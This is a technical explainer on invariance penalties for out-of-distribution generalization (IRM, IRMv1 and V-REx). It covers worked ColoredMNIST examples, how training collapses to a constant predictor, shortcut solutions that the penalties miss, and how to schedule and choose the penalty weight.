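# Training with invariance penalties: penalty schedules, conflicting objectives and how training fails

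## What an invariance penalty is, and the test cases used to study it

An invariance penalty is an extra term in a machine-learning model's training loss. Its designers intend it to be zero when the model relies only on relationships that hold in all of several training datasets, and positive when the model relies on relationships that differ between them. The aim is to keep the model accurate under conditions not represented in its training data. The best-known penalty dates from 2019 and is still in use. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies it and a closely related penalty to find directions inside large language models that correspond to concepts such as toxicity.

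### Environments, risk and spurious features

Most photographs of cows also show grass. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran pictures of cows through a commercial image-recognition service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for two pictures of cows at the seaside. The researchers then measured the effect on photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of the animal pictures from camera locations it had trained on and 41% of those from new locations.

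*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels on sand, so the network can reach a low training error by classifying green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels. It can even reach zero training error by memorizing each of the few cows on sand, as Lopez-Paz (2026) points out in *Against All Likelihood*, but it will still fail on new pictures of cows on sand.

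An *environment* (many papers write "domain") is one of several datasets for the same task, gathered under different conditions, such as photographs of animals from two countries. The *risk* of a model $f$ in environment $e$ is its average loss there, $R^e(f)=\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X^e),Y^e)]$, where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the correct label. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every environment, while a *spurious feature* has a relation that changes. Suppose that 80% of the cows in the first country stand on grass and 90% of those in the second. Grass is a strong clue in both countries, but it is spurious because its strength differs between them. The animal's shape is invariant, since it is an equally good clue in both.

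Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all the training data, with no invariance penalty. It pools the data from the two countries, which discards the only evidence that grass is an unreliable cue. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers routinely do this by shuffling their data. The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, mixed the writers evenly between the training and test sets and lost the information about which patterns held for every writer.

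Comparing environments can reveal only what differs between them. Two random halves of one dataset share all their correlations, including the spurious ones. If both countries photographed 85% of their cows on grass, grass would look as invariant as the cow's shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also stresses this limit.

A regression with two inputs, also from Arjovsky and colleagues, makes the distinction exact. The input $X_1$ is random with variance $\sigma^2$, the target $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of the same variance, and the input $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The environments differ in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. Least squares on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. Least squares on both inputs gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in the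 first environment and 0.95 in the second.

ERM on the pooled data puts a weight of about 0.94 on $X_2$ because this brings the mean squared error below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for $X_1$ alone. This advantage lasts only as long as $X_2$ depends on $Y$. In an environment where an outside cause holds $X_2$ at a million, the ERM predictor is useless, while the predictor that uses $X_1$ is as accurate as before.

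### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It is a search for a representation on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

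The problem has two levels. The outer level minimizes the total risk. The inner level is a separate minimization for each environment, and $w$ has to solve all of them at once. If $\Phi$ encodes the background of the photograph, the best classifier for the second country gives more weight to grass than the best classifier for the first, so no single $w$ is optimal in both and the constraint excludes that $\Phi$. One classifier can be optimal in both countries if $\Phi$ encodes only the shape of the animal. For the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy (the standard loss for classification), the condition means that the expected label given the value of the features is the same in every environment.

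Nobody trains a neural network on this problem directly, because checking the constraint for one candidate $\Phi$ requires solving a complete fitting problem in each environment, and the candidate changes at every training step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty that grows as $w$ gets further from optimal, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

The form of that penalty took some care. An obvious choice is the distance between $w$ and the best classifier of each environment, and in the regression above it misbehaves. As the representation shrinks $X_2$ towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient, so the penalty jumps at exactly the point where $X_2$ disappears, which is the solution one wants. It also fades towards zero when the representation inflates $X_2$ without limit. A smoother choice is the amount by which $w$ violates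 the equations that a least-squares optimum satisfies. That one leaves a loophole: shrink the representation, enlarge the classifier to match, and the penalty tends to zero while the predictions stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues closed the loophole by fixing the classifier at the number 1. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

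Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and outputs the prediction. The "dummy" scale $w$ multiplies that output and is fixed at 1. The gradient with respect to $w$ measures how the risk in environment $e$ would change if we multiplied all of the model's outputs by slightly more than 1. A gradient of zero means that no small rescaling would reduce the risk in that environment. In classification the output is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the model assigns to a label, so rescaling makes the model more or less confident. A model that relies on grass will be overconfident in the country where grass is the weaker clue and underconfident in the other, and both errors increase the penalty.

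This test is weaker than the original one. It checks only one way in which a classifier might improve, and some unwanted models pass it, including one that outputs zero for every input. It also adds a weight, $\lambda$, that the constrained problem did not have and that the user has to choose. With $\lambda=0$ the objective is plain ERM. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the solutions approach those of the constrained problem, at least for linear classifiers.

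### Variance risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed a simpler quantity. Their V-REx objective, for $m$ environments, is

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e}R^e(f)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big).$$

The penalty is the variance of the risks across environments, so it measures how evenly the model performs across them. The reasoning is that if the risk changes little between the training environments, it should not change much when the same kind of difference becomes larger at test time. However, a model can also equalize its risks by doing worse in the easiest environment.

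Papers differ in whether they sum or average over environments, so a published penalty weight is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used. Krueger and colleagues add the variance to the sum of the risks, so their weight is $m$ times the $\lambda$ in the formula above, whereas Karlekar and colleagues average over environments. For IRMv1, *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) notes that summing the penalty over environments instead of averaging it only rescales $\lambda$.

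The two penalties can rank predictors in opposite orders. In the two-input regression, the invariant predictor that uses $X_1$ alone has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, because no rescaling improves it in either environment. But its risks are 10 and 20, with a variance of 25, because the second environment is noisier. The ERM predictor, which puts a heavy weight on $X_2$, has risks of 0.92 and 0.96 and almost no variance, so V-REx favours this spurious solution. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise that no model could remove, and it did badly in their tests when the noise differed between environments. V-REx clearly beat IRM in tests where the mix of inputs also changed, for example where some digits became rarer in one environment.

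### ColoredMNIST

Most work on these penalties starts from ColoredMNIST, a synthetic task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST digits. The recipe has three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, and it matches the shape of the digit 75% of the time.
3. Colour the digit red or green according to the final label, with some errors. The colour matches the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.

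Colour is therefore a better clue than shape in training but a much worse one at test. A predictor that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy in any environment, because the flipped labels are random. A predictor that uses only colour reaches 80% and 90% in the two training environments and 10% at test. Adding shape to colour does not raise the maximum training accuracy, because colour is more reliable in both environments and the best predictor follows it whenever the two conflict. To exceed 75% at test, a model would have to reverse the relationship between colour and label seen in training, which nothing in the training data supports.

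| Predictor | Training accuracy, both environments (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only, best possible | 75 | 75 |
| Colour only, best possible | 85 (80 and 90) | 10 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Oracle (ERM on grey images) | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The V-REx row comes from Krueger and colleagues, and the rows for the other trained models come from Arjovsky and colleagues. ERM relies on colour, as expected. Its training accuracy of 87.4% exceeds the 85% that any rule could achieve on fresh data from the same two environments, so the network must also have fitted some of the random label flips. Models trained with either penalty are less accurate than ERM in training but about 50 points more accurate at test, close to the oracle, a reference model that never saw the colours. The gain is real, but these figures overstate it because, as Krueger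 and colleagues note, some results in their comparison depended on tuning against the test environment, which isn't possible in practice.

The task is simple enough to work out the penalties by hand. A colour-only predictor does best on the pooled data when it is 85% confident. Its gradient with respect to the dummy scale is then $+0.087$ in the first environment, where it is overconfident, and $-0.087$ in the second. The squared gradient is 0.0075 in each environment, and the variance of the two risks happens to be the same. A shape-only predictor that is 75% confident scores zero on both penalties, but its average cross-entropy is 0.56, against 0.42 for colour. In both objectives as written above, $\lambda$ therefore has to exceed about 19 before the shape predictor has the lower total. A real network is not limited to these two predictors, so 19 is not a recommended value, but the calculation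 does show that a weight of 1, a natural first guess, is far too small to remove the shortcut.

Similar test cases can be built from text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, varied their strength between two training environments and reversed them in the test data. They trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model. IRMv1 beat ERM on the reversed data in all nine set-ups, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data that resembled the training set.

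### Benchmarks with real data

In all these tests the experimenter knows the spurious feature and has made sure that it varies, but neither is guaranteed with natural data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as new hospitals, new camera locations and new countries. One of them, Camelyon17, contains 455,954 small images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, in which a model has to detect tumours. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes the standard split, with three hospitals for training, one for validation and the fifth for testing. In the original experiments, ERM reached 93.2% on the hospitals it had trained on. On the new hospital, ERM reached 70.3% and IRM 64.2%, though repeated runs of either method varied by more than six points.

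*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a software testbed that runs competing methods under identical conditions. DomainBed's first release covered nine algorithms on seven image datasets, including ColoredMNIST, and no algorithm beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point. In December 2026, Lopez-Paz, who helped invent IRM, still described the evidence that IRM outperforms ERM as limited.

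The gap between the synthetic and the natural results comes partly from the environments and partly from the training. A penalty that is too strong can make the model predict a constant, while one that is too weak doesn't stop it from using the shortcut. Timing matters too, because the outcome depends on which features the network has learned when the penalty is introduced. Accuracy and invariance often push the weights in different directions. A large network can reduce the penalty to zero on its training data by memorizing the data. Whoever trains the model usually has to choose among the results without any examples from the environment where it will be used.

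## What makes the penalty zero, and why training can collapse to a constant prediction

A model that outputs zero for every input makes both the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties exactly zero. In IRMv1, the dummy scale $w$ multiplies the output, so a zero output stays zero for any $w$. The risk therefore does not depend on $w$, and its gradient with respect to $w$ is zero in every environment. In V-REx, the penalty is the variance of the risks across environments. A logit of zero gives each of two classes a probability of one half, so the cross-entropy is $\ln 2\approx 0.693$ whichever label is correct. All the risks are then equal, and their variance is zero. This *zero predictor* ignores its input, but a large penalty weight can push training toward it.

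The V-REx penalty of a constant predictor depends on the task. In the two-input regression of the previous section, the risk of the zero predictor is the variance of the target, which is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. Its V-REx penalty is the variance of those two risks, 100, which is higher than the invariant predictor's 25. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero in this task too.

Arjovsky and colleagues knew that a null predictor has a penalty of zero, but expected the risk term of the objective to rule it out. They were right about the best solution on ColoredMNIST. The shape-only predictor also has a penalty of zero, and its cross-entropy is 0.56 against the null predictor's 0.69, so its total loss is lower at any penalty weight $\lambda$. The colour-only predictor's total loss is $0.42+0.0075\lambda$, which exceeds 0.69 once $\lambda$ passes about 36. Above that weight, a network that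 has so far learned only colour can reduce its loss by unlearning colour and making a constant prediction. Weights that large are normal. The original search range for ColoredMNIST, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reused in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, runs from 100 to a million.

### The barrier between zero and the useful solution

Comparing finished predictors leaves out how training gets from one to another. A single feature, with no spurious features, is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the label $y$ is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability, and a feature $x$, also $-1$ or $+1$, equals the label 90% of the time in every environment, so the correlation between them is $c=0.8$. The model predicts $\beta x$, and the loss is half the squared error.

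Apart from a constant of ½, the risk is $-c\beta+\beta^2/2$, which is lowest at $\beta=c$. Its gradient with respect to the dummy scale is $-c\beta+\beta^2$, so the IRMv1 objective for one environment is

$$J(\beta)=-c\beta+\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2+\lambda\,(-c\beta+\beta^2)^2.$$

The penalty is zero at $\beta=0$ and at $\beta=c$, and positive in between. The derivative factorizes:

$$J'(\beta)=(\beta-c)\,\big(1+2\lambda\beta(2\beta-c)\big).$$

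One stationary point is the useful solution $\beta=c$. Setting the other factor to zero gives

$$\beta=\tfrac{1}{4}\Big(c\pm\sqrt{c^2-4/\lambda}\Big),$$

which yields two more points once $\lambda$ exceeds $4/c^2$, or 6.25 here. The smaller is a false minimum close to zero, and the larger is the top of a barrier that separates it from the useful solution.

| Penalty weight λ | False minimum at β | Top of the barrier at β | Rise in the objective from one to the other |
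|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 or less | none | none | none |
| 10 | 0.078 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0.394 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0006 | 0.399 | 25 |

At $\lambda=100$, gradient descent with small steps takes a model that starts at $\beta=0.3$ back down to 0.006, while one that starts at 0.5 reaches the useful solution at 0.8, where the total loss is about 0.32 lower. As $\lambda$ grows, the false minimum moves towards zero and the barrier gets higher in proportion to $\lambda$, while the top of the barrier stays at a value of $\beta$ just below $c/2$.

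The cause is underconfidence. When the outputs are too small, enlarging them would reduce the risk, so the gradient with respect to the dummy scale is far from zero and the model is penalized. The penalty disappears if the outputs grow to the right size or shrink to zero, and when they are small, gradient descent on the penalty shrinks them. This happens with invariant features as well as spurious ones.

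A newly initialized network usually produces outputs close to zero, so it starts on the wrong side. Arjovsky and colleagues noted a general version of this problem for linear models. The solutions that satisfy the penalty form several disconnected pieces, one of which contains the zero predictor, so the result depends on the starting point. Kamath and colleagues found that standard optimizers sometimes stopped in local minima of IRMv1 even on a problem with two binary inputs, so they listed all the candidates to find the best solution. The usual way past the barrier is a warm-up, in which the model trains with a zero or small penalty weight until its outputs have grown.

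### When collapse is the best available solution

A warm-up cannot help if the zero predictor has the lowest total loss. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where this follows from the choice of model. The target is $Y=X^2$, where $X$ is normally distributed around zero with a spread that differs between environments, and the model is linear. Although $X$ is the only cause of $Y$, no straight line through the origin captures any of the relationship, and the only linear predictor that makes the penalty zero is $0\cdot X$. For models too simple for their task, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest using validation data to reduce the penalty weight and falling back on ERM.

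Sampling noise can also make a sufficiently flexible model collapse to a constant prediction. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the invariant feature disagreed with the label in exactly 25% of cases. They then changed these rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and perturbed the spurious feature's rates by similar amounts, to imitate the sampling noise in finite datasets. With the exact rates, IRMv1 approached the invariant predictor as the penalty weight increased. With the perturbed rates, it gave similar results at small weights but switched abruptly to the zero predictor at larger ones.

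The one-feature formula gives a rough estimate of where the switch occurs. The three perturbed rates correspond to correlations of 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, and no single $\beta$ other than zero makes the gradient vanish for all three. At the best compromise, a penalty of about 0.000017 per environment remains. The feature reduces the risk by about 0.125, so for a predictor that uses this feature alone, the penalty outweighs the benefit once $\lambda$ exceeds roughly 7,400, which is well within the usual search range. More data raises this threshold because the differences between the estimated rates shrink.

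V-REx collapses more gradually, and the trigger is a real difference in difficulty between environments, which the penalty treats like a poor fit. Suppose that the one invariant feature matches the label 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, so that the correlations are 0.8 and 0.6. The risks then differ by $0.2\beta$, and the V-REx objective is lowest at

$$\beta=\frac{0.7}{1+0.02\lambda}.$$

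The coefficient falls from 0.7 without a penalty to 0.23 at $\lambda=100$ and 0.03 at $\lambda=1{,}000$. The penalty removes a usable feature because that feature works better in one environment than in the other. In this case there is no barrier to cross and no better solution beyond one.

### Zeros that keep the shortcut

There are unwanted solutions besides the zero predictor. Kamath and colleagues reduced ColoredMNIST to two binary inputs, so that every zero of the penalty can be found by hand. The label is again $-1$ or $+1$. The input $x_1$ represents the digit's shape and disagrees with the label at the same rate in every environment, while $x_2$ represents its colour and disagrees at a rate that depends on the environment. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses a version in which shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time, and colour disagrees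 11% of the time in the first environment and 40% in the second.

Take predictors of the form $\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2$ and half the squared error. Shape has a correlation of $c=0.8$ with the label, and colour has a correlation $r_e$ of 0.78 in the first environment and 0.2 in the second. The IRMv1 gradient in environment $e$ is zero when

$$\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+2\beta_1\beta_2\,c\,r_e=c\beta_1+r_e\beta_2.$$

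Each environment gives one such equation, which describes an ellipse through the origin, and the penalty is zero where the two ellipses cross. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $\beta_2(2c\beta_1-1)=0$. If $\beta_2=0$, then $\beta_1$ is either 0 or $c$, which gives the zero predictor and the invariant predictor $0.8x_1$. Otherwise $\beta_1=1/(2c)=0.625$, and substituting back gives $\beta_2=\pm\sqrt{1/2-1/(4c^2)}=\pm0.331$.

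| Predictor | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Average | Variance of the risks | Risk when colour is wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| $0.8x_1$ (invariant) | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 |
| $0.625x_1+0.331x_2$ (shortcut) | 0.121 | 0.217 | 0.169 | 0.0023 | 0.382 |
| $0.625x_1-0.331x_2$ | 0.379 | 0.283 | 0.331 | 0.0023 | 0.118 |
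| ERM, $0.718x_1+0.208x_2$ | 0.136 | 0.187 | 0.162 | 0.0007 | 0.276 |

The first four predictors have an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero, so at any penalty weight the objective ranks them by average risk, and the shortcut comes first with 0.169 against 0.180. The shortcut relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher risk than ERM when colour reverses. In similar environments, with colour error rates of 20% and 25%, Kamath and colleagues found that the IRMv1 solution moved smoothly from the ERM predictor to the shortcut as $\lambda$ increased, so a larger penalty weight made the model rely more on the feature it was supposed to drop.

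Depending on the environment, the shortcut is either too confident when shape and colour agree and too cautious when they disagree, or the reverse. The dummy scale does not detect these errors because it tests only the overall size of the output, and the errors cancel in the average that the gradient measures. The original IRM condition would detect them because it allows any function of the features as the classifier.

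Adding environments does not remove the extra zeros, because any two environments of this kind produce the same four solutions as the full set. It can only change which solution has the lowest risk. With shape wrong 10% of the time, IRMv1 picks the invariant predictor only if colour's average error rate is between about 29% and 71%. The extra zeros exist only when the invariant feature is predictive enough. Léon Bottou derived the exact condition, $c^2 > ½$, which means that shape is wrong less than 14.6% or more than 85.4% of the time. With cross-entropy, the limit corresponding to 14.6% is 7.7%. Standard ColoredMNIST flips 25% of labels, so it is outside this range.

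The practical damage in this example is limited because ERM, the shortcut and the invariant predictor all give shape the larger coefficient, so they make the same yes-or-no decisions and differ only in confidence. Kamath and colleagues trained networks 100 times with random settings on a ColoredMNIST version of their failure case. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the theory for exact optimization had predicted that IRMv1 would be worse.

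The V-REx penalty is not zero for the shortcut, because the difference between the two risks is proportional to $\beta_2(c\beta_1-1)$, which is nonzero there. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.8, the invariant predictor has a lower V-REx total than the shortcut. The zero predictor still has zero penalty, but the model is not trapped there. Every predictor that ignores colour has equal risks, so the model can move from zero to $0.8x_1$ without incurring a penalty. Chen and colleagues add the V-REx penalty to IRMv1 for this reason.

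### Penalties that are almost zero

The two-bit shortcut depends on a weakness of the dummy scale, but non-invariant models can also satisfy the original IRM constraint when there are too few environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show this in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* for data with some invariant features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and $d_e$ spurious features, whose means given the label differ between environments. All the features are normally distributed, and the analysis assumes infinitely many examples, so sampling noise can't explain the result.

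Suppose first that the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and that the representation is linear. If there are no more environments than spurious features, and the environments' averages of those features are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. For example, let grass be a useful clue in one country and worthless in the other, and let blue sky be the reverse, with equal strength. The sum of the two clues is then equally informative in both countries, so the same classifier is optimal for it in both. The sum therefore passes IRM, IRMv1 and V-REx, but it fails in a third country where cows stand on sand under grey skies. With more environments than spurious features, and some mild conditions on how the environments differ, every linear solution drops the spurious features,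 unless the classifier on top is zero.

For nonlinear models Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor in the following way:

1. Draw a ball around the centre of the spurious features for each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of the examples.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, with the classifier that ERM would choose.

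On the training data, this model is almost indistinguishable from the invariant predictor. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most $p=\exp\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$, where $d_e$ is the number of spurious features and $\epsilon>1$ sets the size of the balls. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$. With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon=2$, $p$ is about four in a million. A new environment far from the training environments falls almost entirely outside the balls, where the model behaves like ERM. For example, with unit variances, three training environments and $\epsilon=2$, the new centre might be 3.5 times as far from the training centres as a typical example is from its own centre. The bound then implies that at least 96% of the new examples fall outside the balls. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, and the training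 environments were similar to one another, the model is wrong on more than 90% of the new examples.

The proof shows that such a model exists but leaves open whether training would find it. The construction depends on knowing where each training environment ends, and nothing in gradient descent obviously leads to it. The theorem does rule out any guarantee that a sufficiently small penalty means a flexible network is invariant, even with unlimited data. With limited data, a large network can reach zero penalty without being invariant simply by memorizing its training examples.

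Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, explain why the penalty can be so small. For squared error, excess risk is the natural measure of how far a classifier is from optimal in an environment. It is the amount by which refitting the classifier there would reduce the risk. The IRMv1 penalty is the excess risk multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the features. In the one-feature example above, the excess risk is $(\beta-c)^2/2$ and the penalty is $2\beta^2$ times that. At the false minimum for $\lambda=100$, the penalty is only 0.000025, even though refitting would reduce the risk by 0.315, almost all the reduction the feature can provide.

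With several features, the factor lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the matrix of their average products, up to a constant. These eigenvalues measure how much the features vary in different directions. A feature that is nearly always zero contributes a tiny eigenvalue, so the penalty can be small even when the excess risk is large. The spurious features in the ball construction are of this type, because the model sets them to zero for all but a few training examples.

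Khezeli and colleagues propose a remedy, IRMv2, which penalizes the excess risk itself and refits the classifier at every step. In the one-feature example this removes the barrier, because refitting turns any nonzero $\beta$ into 0.8. They prove that a solution with the same optimal classifier in every environment uses no spurious features, unless that classifier is zero. The proof assumes squared error, linear representations, more environments than spurious features, and conditions on how the environments differ. Their experiments on two small synthetic classification problems were inconclusive. Among the methods without access to the answer, only IRMv2 beat random guessing on one problem, and only IRMv1 did on the other.

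### Recognizing a collapsed model

Since an invariant model and a collapsed one both have a penalty near zero, the penalty has to be read together with the accuracy and the loss in each environment. For ColoredMNIST the idealized values are easy to tell apart:

| Model | Training accuracy by environment (%) | Cross-entropy by environment | IRMv1 penalty | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
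| Collapsed | 50 and 50 | 0.69 and 0.69 | 0 | 50 |
| Colour only | 80 and 90 | 0.51 and 0.34 | 0.0075 | 10 |
| Shape only | 75 and 75 | 0.56 and 0.56 | 0 | 75 |

Collapse leaves training accuracy near chance and the loss near $\ln 2$ in every environment. A model that relies on the shortcut is accurate in training, but its accuracy and loss differ between environments. This difference is a better warning sign than the penalty, because the two-bit shortcut has an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero even though its risks in the training environments are 0.121 and 0.217. The difference doesn't prove that a model uses the shortcut, since environments can also differ in how noisy they are. When the spurious feature is known, changing it shows which failure occurred, because recolouring a digit changes the output of a shortcut model but not that of a collapsed model.

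The value $\ln 2$ applies when the two classes are equally common. If 90% of the examples belong to one class in every environment, a model that always gives that class a probability of 90% has an accuracy of 90%, a cross-entropy of 0.33 and a penalty of zero under both methods. The right comparison is therefore the best constant prediction for the class frequencies in the data.

Accuracy can also stay high after a collapse, because it depends only on which side of the threshold an output falls. At the false minimum in the one-feature example, the model outputs $\pm0.006$ where it should output $\pm0.8$. It is still right 90% of the time, but its loss of 0.495 is barely below the zero predictor's 0.5. Measuring the spread of the outputs reveals the collapse. If fitting a single multiplier to the outputs on the training data then lowers the loss sharply, the model has kept a useful feature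 and only its scale has collapsed.

Test accuracy is misleading when the shortcut reverses. On ColoredMNIST, a collapsed model scores 50%, which looks like a gain of more than 30 points over ERM's 17.1%. Even beating chance was difficult in the random search reported in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which tried 340 settings on each of several versions of ColoredMNIST where the mix of digits or colours also changed. In the versions with the largest changes, IRM never exceeded 50% at test, and V-REx did so in 2% to 24% of trials.

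## Choosing the penalty weight and when to raise it

Setting the penalty weight $\lambda$ high from the first step usually traps the network near a constant prediction, on the wrong side of the barrier near zero, but if $\lambda$ stays small, the network keeps relying on the shortcut. The usual compromise is to train in two phases and raise $\lambda$ suddenly between them.

### The standard schedule

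The full procedure has four steps, though not every experiment uses all of them:

1. Train with $\lambda$ at 0 or 1 until the network has learned features that predict the label. This is the warm-up.
2. Raise $\lambda$ to its final value in a single jump.
3. From then on, divide the whole loss by $\lambda$.
4. Reset the optimizer at the jump, so that it no longer averages over gradients from the warm-up.

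In the original ColoredMNIST experiment, the penalty weight jumps near step 190, and its final value is between 10,000 and 100,000. Every step uses all the training images, so each step is one epoch, or one full pass through the data.

The warm-up lets the outputs grow past the barrier. In the one-feature example of the previous section, the outputs have to reach about half their final size, which takes gradient descent about 70 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. A real network needs longer because it has to learn its features first. A penalty weight of 1 does little harm during the warm-up because the barrier appears only at a weight of 6.25, and the penalty begins to favour shape over colour on ColoredMNIST only at about 19.

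Dividing the loss by $\lambda$ controls the size of the gradient steps. It doesn't change the best solution, because it scales the risk and the penalty by the same factor. Without the division, the penalty's gradients at $\lambda=100{,}000$ are 100,000 times as large as at $\lambda=1$, and plain gradient descent would move the model far from what it had learned. With it, the penalty keeps the size it has at $\lambda=1$, and the risk is scaled down to a hundred-thousandth of its earlier size. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes the same precaution as lowering the learning rate in proportion to the increase in the weight. In an experiment on company finances, Krueger and colleagues kept the penalty's coefficient at 1 and multiplied the risk by 0.0001 after 1,000 steps, which is equivalent to a penalty weight of 10,000.

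The reset matters for optimizers that use past gradients to scale their updates. Adam, the optimizer used for ColoredMNIST, divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Multiplying the loss by a constant therefore barely affects the updates, but changing that constant during training can change them a lot. If the gradients suddenly become much larger at step 190 and keep pointing the same way, then with Adam's default settings the updates grow to nearly three times their normal size within about a dozen steps. If the gradients instead become much smaller, as they can after the loss is divided by the penalty weight, the old average makes the updates too small. That average takes roughly 1,000 steps to fade, but a ColoredMNIST run lasts only a few hundred.

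Karlekar and colleagues used this recipe for the IRM and V-REx baselines in their study of concept directions. They trained linear classifiers on the internal activations of language models, raised the penalty weight from 1 to its final value after 10, 50 or 100 epochs, and reinitialized the optimizer at that point. They chose the final weight using validation data that resembled the training data. For IRM, they chose 10 in five of the ten set-ups, 100 in two and 500 in three. For V-REx, they chose 1 in four set-ups, so the weight never rose in those.

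The baselines did badly when the test data reversed the training correlations, but the schedule may not be the cause. In one task, the classifier had to tell singular subjects from plural ones. The two environments were simple phrases and phrases with a relative clause. In training, 95% of the singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of the plural ones were in phrases with a relative clause. When the test data reversed these proportions, accuracy on activations from the tenth layer of GPT-2 was 19.2% for ordinary logistic regression, 20.6% for IRM and 22.3% for V-REx.

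Both penalties are zero here for a classifier that detects only the relative clause. If singular and plural are equally common, this classifier is right 95% of the time in each environment and can be perfectly calibrated in both, so its risks are equal and no rescaling improves it. Neither penalty could therefore have penalized this shortcut under any weight or schedule.

### How large the weight should be

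Published weights for IRMv1 and V-REx differ by many orders of magnitude:

| Task and source | Weights tried | Weight raised after |
|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* | 100 to 1,000,000 | 50 to 250 steps |
| Company finances, same source | 10,000 | 1,000 steps |
| Simulated robot control, same source | 0.01 to 10 | 5,000 to 20,000 steps |
| Concept directions, Karlekar and colleagues | 1 to 500 | 10 to 100 epochs |

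Part of the spread comes from units. Both penalties are squares of quantities measured in the units of the loss, so doubling the loss doubles the risk but quadruples the penalty, and the weight must be halved to keep the same balance. A weight tuned for cross-entropy is therefore not a useful guide for squared error on unscaled targets.

The other part comes from how much the environments differ. If colour matched the label 84% and 86% of the time in the two ColoredMNIST training environments, instead of 80% and 90%, the difference would be a fifth as large, and the penalty on a colour-only predictor would be about a twenty-fifth as large. The weight at which shape overtakes colour would rise from 19 to about 460. Environments that barely differ need very large weights, but sampling noise limits how large a useful weight can be.

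That limit can be estimated for ColoredMNIST, which has 25,000 images in each training environment. The random label flips do not balance perfectly in a finite sample, so even a model that uses only shape has a small gradient with respect to the dummy scale. After the best overall rescaling, the squared gradient averages about 0.000005, which adds 0.05 to the loss at $\lambda=10{,}000$ and 0.45 at $\lambda=100{,}000$. Shape lowers the cross-entropy by only 0.13 compared with a constant prediction, so the constant prediction has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ reaches somewhere in the tens of thousands.

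The original penalty weights are in or near this region, yet the trained networks did not collapse. One likely reason is that a network can cancel the leftover gradient in ways that a rule that uses only shape cannot, such as by fitting a few of the flipped labels.

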